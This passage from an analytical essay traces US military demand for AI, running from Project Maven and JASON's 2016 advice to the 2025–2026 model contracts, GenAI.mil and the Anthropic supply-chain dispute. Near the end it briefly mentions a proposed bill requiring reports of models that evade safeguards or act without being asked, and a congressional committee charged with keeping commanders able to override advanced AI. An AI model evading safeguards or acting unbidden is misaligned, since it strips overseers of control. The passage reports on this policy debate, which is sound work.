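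None of Maven's six founding members was an expert in AI or computer science, so they began by looking for partners. More than 100 companies came to an event for possible suppliers, Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* reports. The team then worked on several things at once:

- **Labelling.** People marked up more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It needed this many because the same object looks different from another height or angle, or through a poorer camera.
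- **Computing.** The department had spent billions of dollars on cloud computing, but none of it suited the training of neural networks. Maven had to build its own clusters of graphics chips.
- **Trials.** Analysts who knew the campaign tried early versions and told the developers what was wrong, while others were still labelling images.
- **Installation.** Engineers fitted the software into existing military systems in rounds of 90 days.

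The first product, for video from the ScanEagle reconnaissance drone, reached the Middle East in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The project had received its funding little more than six months earlier and cost about $70 million. Cukor hoped that an analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. Allen called the result "frankly incredible", but he wrote within weeks of the delivery and gave no error rates or measure of how much more video the analysts processed. His account is good evidence that the department could field deep learning quickly, but much weaker evidence of how well the software worked.

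Maven's method was far more general than its product. JASON had pointed out a few months earlier that the department could take a public network already trained on ordinary photographs and retrain only its top few layers. Most of the network handles features common to all sorts of pictures, so it can stay as it is. Engineers therefore start with a general network and add a narrow task with little extra training. Researchers had worked in the opposite direction with EMYCIN, removing the medical knowledge from a narrow program to get a general one.

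Maven's narrowness shows little sign of a specifically military preference. Civilian experts advised starting small, and commercial image-recognition software in 2017 also worked from fixed lists of objects. The military's contribution was to choose Maven's 38 classes of object.

Google was one of Maven's suppliers. When its involvement became known in 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and a dozen resigned, according to press reports that Best Practice AI summarises. That June the company said it would not renew the contract. Cukor had promised that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", but Allen had already noted that drone video can also help decide whether a person is open to attack. The project continued with other companies, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, later added general-purpose models. The dispute affected which companies did the work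 more than how broad the work was. It also showed that the military now depended on commercial suppliers, whereas in the 1960s the leading researchers had relied on DARPA's money.

### JASON's advice on general AI

JASON is a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. In 2016 the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering asked it about AGI in particular. Officials there were unhappy that existing robots and software worked in structured, narrow settings but coped badly with the open and uncertain ones that mattered most to the department. They wrote that to get machines that could handle a variety of situations, "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence". Strategic Computing's planners had made much the same argument in 1983, using the example of the radar that lost four aircraft.

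The officials asked four questions. The table paraphrases them and JASON's answers.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Have there been the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire and organise knowledge in general? | Generally, no. Recent progress applies to many areas but still comes one domain at a time. |
| Can researchers create elements of general intelligence for reasoning and planning in large, uncertain domains? | Deep learning works in some open domains, notably city driving, but not because anyone has created elements of general intelligence. |
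| Is the science of social understanding good enough to build machines that earn trust and represent their users' goals? | On trust, no. On goals, there is considerable potential. |
| Can people trust such machines to perform correctly, and check that they will? | Methods for checking them are immature. |

JASON concluded that AGI was "at most a small part" of AI's relevance to defence. It recommended a modest portfolio of AGI research and much more support for AI that helps people do their jobs.

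The scientists worried more about reliability. A product that meets 80% of a need may be good enough for a company to sell, they wrote, but many military uses require the other 20%. They imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver. It would manage on a highway, but engineers would also have to prepare for a traffic light that changes when half the trucks have passed, a flat tyre, or a wrong turn that forces the column to reverse. Preparing for such cases makes a project more specific to one job, even if it started with a general method.

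Learned software also makes requirements harder to write, because some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a program finds 90 of the 100 trucks in a set of videos and also labels 10 buses as trucks. It has found 90% of the trucks, and 90% of its truck labels are correct. A contract could require both figures without specifying that mistaking a school bus for an ammunition truck is unacceptable. JASON therefore wanted testers to look for unexpected weaknesses as well as check the written requirements.

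The study described the field fairly in 2016, but by 2026 its forecast had proved poor. JASON saw "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI and thought the new methods might affect it "only modestly", but the general-purpose models that followed are deep neural networks. These models learn mostly by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which avoids one of the limits JASON had identified, the need for large sets of labelled examples. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) describes a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol on what might signal a move towards more general and autonomous systems. Three months after the forum, Congress ordered the department to set up its committee on AGI.

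JASON went wrong partly by treating AGI as a small, separate field of research and judging it by that field's progress. It did not consider that general systems might come from the mainstream methods it praised. Of the fifteen outside speakers who briefed the group, only Peter Norvig of Google worked for a company. But few people predicted better at the time. As late as 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that experts generally expected general AI to take "many decades".

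Defence officials had asked for a science of general intelligence, but JASON, their scientific advisory group, told them to spend modestly on it because the field was not moving fast. Jack Schwartz had cut DARPA's general expert systems for a similar reason in the late 1980s. His scepticism held up for much longer than JASON's, but a commander's wish for a narrower tool was not the deciding factor in either case.

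### AI Next

Twenty months after JASON reported, DARPA (2018) announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion. The agency described the history of AI as a series of waves, the first based on hand-written rules for narrow tasks and the second on statistical learning. It wanted a third, in which machines would understand context and acquire new knowledge for themselves. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, spoke of turning computers "from specialized tools to partners in problem-solving" (Daigle, 2018).

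According to the University of Houston's *AI Next*, the work included common-sense reasoning and software that explains its decisions, but also office tasks such as vetting someone for a security clearance within a week. DARPA's *AI Next* counts some 50 programmes, new and existing, so part of the $2 billion was for research already under way. *US military investing $2 bn in 'next generation' artificial intelligence (2018)* mentions about 20 existing projects that the money would support over five years. Spread evenly over five years, $2 billion is $400 million a year, a little over 1% of the $30 billion estimate for industry.

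Two DARPA programmes worked on abilities that any general system would need. Lifelong Learning Machines, which began in 2017, looked for ways to teach a neural network a new task without erasing what it had already learned. Machine Common Sense, announced in 2018, dealt with everyday knowledge that people rarely put into words, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a box. One part compared software with what psychologists know about infants.

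The programmes mainly produced research methods, data and tests. Researchers on the first developed shared measures of how much a system forgets and how far practice at one task helps with the next. The second helped fund software that let a four-legged robot, trained entirely in simulation, adjust its walk to sand, pebbles and stairs. These were useful advances in general methods, but they fell far short of Walker's partner in problem-solving. The closest system to that by the end of 2022 was ChatGPT, which a company developed.

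Military demand does not explain this outcome well, because DARPA's aim and much of the work it funded were general. The agency had far less money than the companies, and its planners thought statistical learning would need something new added before machines could reason about context. The companies got further, at least at first, by training much larger networks on much more text.

### What the military's calls for proposals asked for

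Other military offices were more doubtful about deep learning than DARPA. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) found that defence calls for research proposals in 2017 and 2018 criticised the method's "crippling fragility" and its need for large amounts of data. Several calls prohibited applicants from using it. The tone changed around 2020, and by 2024 AI was a prominent theme even in calls on mathematics, neuroscience and materials.

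These prohibitions are some of the best evidence from the period that military needs could steer researchers away from a general method. The officials wanted machines that behaved predictably and learned from little data, and deep learning did neither. But the researchers mention only "several" such calls, and a ban on the dominant method can also protect less fashionable ones, as critics of DARPA's speech tests had wanted.

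Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 federal calls for proposals and narrowed them to 7,187 documents that the Department of Defense had issued between late 2007 and late 2023. To help choose what to read closely, they made the collection searchable, grouped calls that recurred from year to year, and used a statistical program to sort passages into 40 topics. They then interpreted what they read, and they describe their findings as indicative, not as a survey of the whole collection.

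Widder and colleagues mainly argue that these calls for research enlist academics in military aims while letting them avoid questions of moral responsibility. Academics often accept military money for basic research because they think of it as separate from weapons, but the researchers argue that the calls undermine this distinction. One fellowship invites "blue sky" ideas but also requires a connection to long-term national security. In a call for research on laser sensing, the Army suggested that the technology could help aim artillery.

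They make a good case that the calls tie basic research to war, but this does not make the research narrow. In 2010, DARPA asked for a camera with "visual intelligence" that could learn what actions look like from a few examples, apply what it had learned in new places, work out what had happened out of view, and predict what people would do next. The camera was for surveillance from unmanned ground vehicles, but the abilities DARPA wanted were broad. In 2021, DARPA sought software that would let vehicles, ships and drone swarms respond to events their designers had not predicted. Both calls combined military relevance with generality, as Licklider's argument for funding AI had in the 1960s.

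The calls also followed trends in academic research. In 2011 officials invited work on modelling deception without prescribing a technique, but later calls named specific kinds of neural network soon after they became popular among researchers. Widder and colleagues call this "mutual enlistment", because officials and researchers each shape what the other asks for. It looks more like technology push than demand pull, and it narrowed the choice of methods even though soldiers had not asked for that.

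The calls for proposals show what officials hoped to fund, which is better evidence of the content of research than the university funding totals that DARPA's critics cited in 2005. They do not show which proposals won or what the winners did, and a scientist may add a paragraph about the battlefield to a proposal without changing the research. The researchers also did not compare the military calls with those of a civilian agency, so their study cannot show how far the narrowing to particular techniques was specific to the military.

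### Open and specified topics in Air Force grants

Howell and colleagues provide stronger evidence about cause and effect, though not about AI in particular. The Air Force added open competitions to its conventional ones in May 2018, and the economists compared firms that narrowly won an award of either kind with firms that narrowly lost. Evaluators scored every application on its technology, team and commercial prospects, and the budget determined how many of the top scorers won.

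One evaluator would have had difficulty changing a result. About 81% of applicants had at least one score that would have put them on the other side of the cutoff. Larger grants cannot explain the success of the open awards either, as these were worth about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months in the conventional competitions.

An open award raised a firm's chance of a later defence contract by an estimated 11.4 percentage points. This is the sum of two estimates. A conventional award lowered the chance by 8.6 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the effect of an open award was 20 points higher. The margin of error is wide, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. An open award also raised a firm's chance of getting venture capital by about 12 points.

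The open competitions attracted younger firms, which might have done better anyway. Howell and colleagues therefore looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Winning the open award still raised these firms' chance of a defence contract by 15.1 percentage points, so the freedom to choose what to propose seems to matter in itself. One of the economists, Jason Rathje, worked for the Air Force, and another held an unpaid government post for the research. However, the comparison left them little room to favour the reform.

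One of their measures comes fairly close to breadth. They rated the originality of each patent as

1 − Σ *c*²

where each *c* is the share of the patent's citations that go to one class of technology. A patent that cites only one class scores 0. If its citations are spread evenly over four classes, it scores 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75. An open award raised a firm's chance of a patent with an above-average score (strictly, above the median) by 7 points, and a conventional award had no such effect.

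This shows that winners of open awards drew on a wider range of earlier work, not that they made products with a wider range of uses. A sensor that can only find submarines might combine ideas from optics, biology and chip design. Firms in the open competitions were also free to propose very specific products. Anduril, a defence start-up, won its first government contract through an open award in 2019, and in 2024 it became one of two companies the Air Force chose to build a new combat drone.

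The Department of Energy runs the closest civilian equivalent, a similar grant scheme whose topics tend to be broader and may cover a whole field such as geothermal energy. In an earlier study, Howell found that the department's awards had strong positive effects, unlike the Air Force's conventional ones. The department also gives more of its awards to newcomers, so broad topics may not fully explain the difference. But the Air Force also got good results once it stopped specifying the product. In 2022 Congress required every part of the Department of Defense with such a scheme to hold at least one open competition a year.

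## 2023 to 2026: Defence agencies buy general-purpose models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, companies began selling general-purpose models to anyone with a subscription, giving defence officials an option that Kahn and Cooper never had. Previously, officials could buy a narrow product that worked or pay for research on a broad one that might not. Now one model could summarise an intelligence report, write software and answer questions about a parts catalogue, and nobody had to write a requirement for each job.

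The Department of Defense began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that by the summer of 2025 the armed services were using such software for jobs from technical support to finding files.

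### The agreements of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies would help build "agentic" workflows, in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses tools such as databases. The announcement (CDAO 2025) mentions "a variety of mission areas", and Albon noted that the Pentagon did not say which missions. The department chose its suppliers first and left most of the tasks open, whereas Project Maven had started in 2017 with 38 classes of object to identify in drone video.

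According to the same announcement, the office was giving military headquarters access to many of the latest models "for general purpose use". Few earlier purchases show so directly that a military customer was asking for general systems. In the 1980s, the Air Force had been almost as open about what the Pilot's Associate might do, but that system was for one cockpit.

More detail came out in September 2026, after a news organisation sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and the wording seems broad enough to cover almost any military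 task.

The papers also set up an exchange of information. The department could give the companies test data from its own work and brief them on its missions and on threats, partly to inform what they developed and released. The companies would brief officials on how well their models performed and where the technology was heading. They would also take part in simulated crises, forecast risks, and comment on the department's strategy for adopting AI.

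The department was therefore paying its suppliers partly to advise it on what it should want. This is less like demand pull than like the arrangement Newell described at IPTO, where the people who received the money strongly influenced the office's thinking. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. They have a similar conflict when they advise a customer on how much AI to adopt.

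Later versions of the contracts added products, but the government blacked out their descriptions. The finished prototypes could be much narrower than the stated purpose, as the installed systems of earlier programmes often were.

### Models that seldom refuse

Commercial models refuse some requests, usually for safety reasons. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refused to help rank targets for drone strikes. One of the released papers, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates".

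Accounts differ on whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, recorded OpenAI's agreement to a version of the contract with the same number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the text was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it rejected the clause after the department proposed it in a draft, and that the final agreement leaves it out. The department says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI.

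The draft clause was rejected, but it is still good evidence of what the department wanted. It combined two aims that could conflict. Fewer refusals would make a model broader in use, because it would attempt more kinds of task. Designing the model for national security could make it narrower if that involved extra training in the field. The clause did not specify which problems the models were for or how to measure a refusal rate.

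### GenAI.mil

The department's widest use of general models is GenAI.mil, a website running by December 2025 that lets staff use commercial chatbots on government systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy, issued the next month (Department of War, 2026), set the goal of giving all three million civilian and military staff access to leading models at every classification level. The site first offered Google's Gemini, then added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026).

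Nobody could write a requirement covering the work of three million people, so the department supplied the model, left staff to find uses for it, and set up a task force to help them. By July 2026 the task force was simplifying routine work for Army units including the 82nd Airborne Division, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. That month it taught sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Forty years earlier, the Navy had tested FRESH at the same base, and specialist developers had needed about two years to produce a prototype that did one job. The Defense Science Board had hoped in 1984 that units in the field would eventually build their own applications from generic tools, and general-purpose models have made that possible, at least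 for simple jobs.

Experience with GenAI.mil has been mixed. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes several anonymous officials. One now refuses to review work unless the team has run it through AI at least once, partly to make them learn. Another pays for Claude at home and claims to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other programs to it or use it inside an email inbox.

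The complaint about agents is hard to reconcile with the lessons at Pearl Harbor, so access may have varied between groups. A single official's estimate of a twelvefold difference is also weak evidence of how much time the models save. But the official's complaint was about the model's connections to other software, not its abilities. A chatbot that cannot open a calendar or a database is a narrower system than the same chatbot with access to both, so a military user can have a general model and still get limited use from it.

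### Maven changes its models

Maven has grown from software that found objects in drone video into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. The department's AI office (CDAO) still describes it as a tool for combining sensor data and detecting objects in real time. By July 2025 the department had also built general-purpose models into this specialised platform, so that analysts could use them on data already in the system.

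The department relied on Claude until its dispute with Anthropic in early 2026. On 10 September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Maven had moved to other models months before. He said that about 90% of the department's classified work had switched and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was defending a decision he had helped carry out, and he gave no test results.

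We can learn more from the change about the kind of product the department was buying. When the Autonomous Land Vehicle encountered a new kind of road, its engineers had to write another program. Maven's operators, by contrast, kept their platform and replaced one general model with others from different companies. Michael said that, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, because the leader in the field changes every month or even every week. A buyer who thinks this way wants access to whichever general model is best at the time and a platform that can accept the next one, rather than a product tailored to one mission.

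### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Anthropic's July 2025 contract covered prototypes. When the department wanted to use Claude more widely on classified networks, the company asked for terms that would rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use the model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to sign, and in late February and early March 2026 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts.

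Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The government's main argument was that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in the words of acting attorney general Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation.

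This was a demand for permission to use Claude more broadly, not for a model with broader abilities. Lifting the two restrictions would not have made Claude better at any task. Still, the demand shows how far the department had moved from its usual practice of stating in advance what a system is for, since it now wanted to decide that later. It was also unusual that the supplier, rather than the department, thought the technology too unreliable for some military work, much as JASON had warned in 2017.

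The department could have met its need for breadth by changing suppliers. In a March ruling (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*), a federal judge in San Francisco noted that everyone in the case, including Anthropic, agreed the department was free to do so. The legal question was whether the government had broken the law by going further, banning Anthropic government-wide and ordering military contractors to stop doing business with it.

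The courts have since disagreed, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. In August 2026 the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked both the ban and the order to contractors. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and described the record supporting the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had acted reasonably and rejected the claim of retaliation.

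On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

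OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, at the height of the dispute. It says the contract also excludes mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The wording published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* ties at least some of these limits to existing law, and The Intercept argues that the deal in effect permits whatever the government considers legal. In May the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to put their technology on classified networks under the broad terms "for lawful operational use" (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

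### What the sums of money show

The four agreements of 2025 could together be worth $800 million over two years, or $400 million a year. That is roughly the annual funding of DARPA's AI Next campaign, and about 0.04% of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

Actual spending may be much lower, because a ceiling is the most the department can pay under a contract without changing it. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025), the four companies compete for task orders, which are instructions to do specific work at an agreed price. If the department ordered only $15 million of work from one company, that company would receive $15 million, not $200 million. The contracts were also for prototypes, and Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet* identifies them as Other Transaction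 Agreements, which avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. Money for large-scale use can come through other contracts, so the ceilings may also understate what the department spends on general models.

The military has also kept buying narrower systems, on a much larger scale. The department's budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, more than 30 times the annual value of the four ceilings. Most of these systems do one family of tasks. In July 2026, for example, the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the Marine Corps had chosen an autonomous weapon called Bullfrog to help defend against drones. The department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after Hegseth proposed it, an internal memo gave officials a series of early deadlines, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines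 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

The 30-fold gap between these figures is a poor measure of how much drones and general models matter to the department. A drone budget has to cover airframes, engines, batteries and replacements for crashed drones. A company that sells a general model has already paid to train it, mostly with other customers in mind, and can serve one more customer for little more than the cost of the computing, so the military could depend heavily on a model while paying little for it.

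The dispute with Anthropic is better evidence of dependence, because Claude had become difficult to remove in the middle of a war, even though its contract was capped at $200 million. The Clearinghouse notes that the department banned other contractors from using Anthropic but required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The Intercept cites a March Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite the ban.

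Military money looks even smaller beside private investment. Hegseth's strategy says the department should take advantage of the "hundreds of billions" of dollars of private capital going into American AI. That figure covers data centres and much else besides training models. But even if the total were only $200 billion, the four ceilings combined would equal 0.4% of it. Anthropic says the supply-chain designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, many times the maximum value of its 2025 agreement. The threat of losing other customers probably gave the department more influence over the company than the contract did.

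Military demand is unlikely to have caused the move to general-purpose models. Companies built them for a far larger commercial market, and the defence department bought them once they worked.

### Whether military work makes a model narrower

A general model can become part of a narrow system without changing. Staff at a naval depot, for example, could give a model the repair manuals for one type of pump and tell it to answer only questions about that pump. The depot's assistant would be narrow, but the model behind it could still translate letters if given other instructions. Engineers might also connect the assistant to stock records and let it order parts, which would add an ability useful only at the depot.

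Further training alters a model more than other adjustments do because it changes the connections inside the neural network. A copy trained on thousands of repair reports might get better at diagnosing pumps and worse at translation, since new learning can overwrite old. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme had studied this problem. The copy would be narrower than the original, but the company could still sell the original to everyone else.

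The contracts allowed for all of this, since they referred to the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. DefenseScoop, the news site that publishes Vincent's reporting, describes the models on government networks as "military-tuned". Neither phrase shows how much extra training the models received. To find out whether the tuning narrowed them, testers would have to give the military and commercial versions the same wide range of tasks and compare the scores.

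Another part of the department's policy discourages heavy tailoring. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. If engineers spent six months training a model for naval logistics, five newer models might arrive before they finished, and they would have to repeat the work for each. Instructions and database connections are much easier to carry over to a new model. The rule therefore favours general models with a thin layer of military software around them.

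OpenAI's contract of February 2026 suggests that much of the adaptation will happen inside the military. It allows the company to place engineers there, including at the commands that run operations, to help staff install and use the system. FRESH's developers had also worked beside its users, and that arrangement produced a narrow tool. Similar arrangements may now produce many narrow tools, all built on one general model.

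Military work could also affect the models that companies sell to everybody. The contracts allowed the department to supply its own test data and briefings to inform what the companies developed. To do well on such tests, a company might make its next model better at analysing satellite images or defending networks. Given the sums involved, this seems more likely to add a few skills to a general-purpose model than to turn it into a narrow one.

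### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader. The table paraphrases their purposes.

| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Discover and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up the development of AI-based simulations |
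| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed methods of deterrence with pressure that can change, and whose results officials can interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to leading general models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out a fast and secure way to build agents for office work |

Most of these projects are defined by a field of activity, which leaves open what the software should do. Agent Network resembles the battle-management system that DARPA promised in 1983. The projects also brought back Cooper's method of scheduled demonstrations. Project leaders had to report progress every month and show a first result to a military user within six months.

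Such deadlines pushed the builders of the Autonomous Land Vehicle towards narrow shortcuts. Deadlines may do less harm in 2026 because the main technology already works, as it did for Stanley in 2005. A team with six months and a capable general model will probably build on that model. But current models may not yet be good enough for parts of battle management, and there teams could again be tempted to build something that works only in the demonstration.

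In the strategy, Hegseth also targeted the process that had narrowed military systems before they entered service. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the possible "blockers" and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by law. He wrote that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not always behave as people intend. Some defence research offices had banned deep learning from proposals in 2017 and 2018 because it was fragile, but by 2026 the head of the department was willing to accept unreliable behaviour in exchange for speed.

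That willingness may not last. The strategy is one secretary's policy, and a serious accident could restore the demand for strict testing. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have already proposed a bill that would make companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more report dangerous flaws, including models that evade safeguards or act without being asked. The bill would also require the department to monitor its suppliers and their models continuously, which suits a general system better than a single test against a list of functions.

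In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on President Trump's order. The department said that the new name did not alter the mission and that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reported that experts had asked the department to publish more about the office's work. The new name states a very general aim, but there is little evidence so far that the department has begun to build superintelligence.

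### China's use of American models

In July 2026 C4ISRNET reported that Chinese military researchers had also used commercial general-purpose models, including those of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, to train AI systems for defence. Here too, companies had built the models for other customers before the military researchers applied them. However, what researchers try in a laboratory can differ a good deal from what China's armed forces buy.

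### The committee on advanced AI

Congress required the Pentagon to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 to look further ahead, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act. The members include the second-ranking officer of each armed service and the under secretaries for research, purchasing and intelligence. They must meet at least every three months, and the department must publish the unclassified part of their report.

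The law requires the committee to study several possible routes to AGI. The list starts with today's leading models and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and also includes AI agents, chips that imitate the brain, and ideas from cognitive science. Congress put mainstream AI first on the list, whereas JASON had treated AGI as a small, separate field. The committee must also estimate the money, staff and infrastructure the department would need, and work out how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them.

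Most of these duties are ones a customer would have. The committee must also plan how to defend against an adversary that uses advanced AI, but the section provides no money for building AGI, and its authority expires on 31 December 2027.

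## What the record predicts about a government-led advanced AI project

The committee that Congress set up under Section 1535 can study AGI but not build it. Some people have urged the US government to build AGI, fund it or take over the companies working on it. Their reasons vary widely, and only some of the plans are military.

### The proposals

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security, made the most direct proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, which defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and can surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This aim was broader than even Strategic Computing's.

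The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in a system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first. The plan was partly military, but the commissioners did not name a weapon, a department to run the programme, or a test of whether anyone had reached AGI. LatestLY reported that a year later their top recommendation was a new agency for export controls and other economic powers.

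In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, rather than recommended, "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system helping novices make biological weapons, to convince officials that the technology would decide wars. He thought the leading companies would then merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

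Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement that would be "functionally a project of the national security state", though the military would not necessarily employ the researchers. It might resemble the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He expected this because he thought companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, no chief executive should command such power, and competition would push companies to neglect safety.

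Critics accept much of Aschenbrenner's account of AI's military importance but reject his conclusion. Every tank and missile depends on electricity at some stage, yet the United States never had a Manhattan Project for electricity. The government buys power and steel on the open market and keeps the design of the finished bomber secret. On this view, nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their production.

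The disagreement depends on how much work it takes to make a general model useful to the military. If staff must add secret data, tools and instructions, the government can protect those and buy the model from a company. GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System have worked roughly this way so far. But if the model is already a powerful weapon when training ends, a thief who copies it gets nearly everything. A government can also control the huge amount of computing needed to train a leading model, whereas electricity had no similar point of control.

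The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI agents and "domain-specific foundation models". The department says the goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

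Genesis is mostly civilian, although the department is also responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Horwath (2026) reports in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* that Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the department's weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, and puts the whole mission at $5 billion. Aschenbrenner expected a single cluster of computers for training AI to cost more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, so Genesis's budget is too small for the project he described.

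Other proposals concern who should own AI companies. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as close to what Senator Bernie Sanders had argued days earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) treats such stakes mainly as a way to share wealth. A government shareholder would receive some of the profits without having to tell the company what to build.

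In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further and calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Ackerman wants public ownership but is not proposing a defence project. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman objects that the industry is "embedding itself within the Security State".

### Sole builder, funder or customer

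These plans give the state different amounts of control. As the sole builder, the state directs all the country's leading research and has no domestic rival. Aschenbrenner's merged project would come close to this, even if contractors did the work. As a funder, the state pays private builders, who can compete with one another and sell to others, as under the USCC's plan. As a customer, it buys what companies have already developed at their own expense, as the Defense Department did in its 2025 agreements.

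Genesis combines the last two roles. The department funds research teams, while companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into its consortium, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026). The companies bring general technology built for other customers, and the government brings scientific problems and data.

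### Why a defence-led project might narrow

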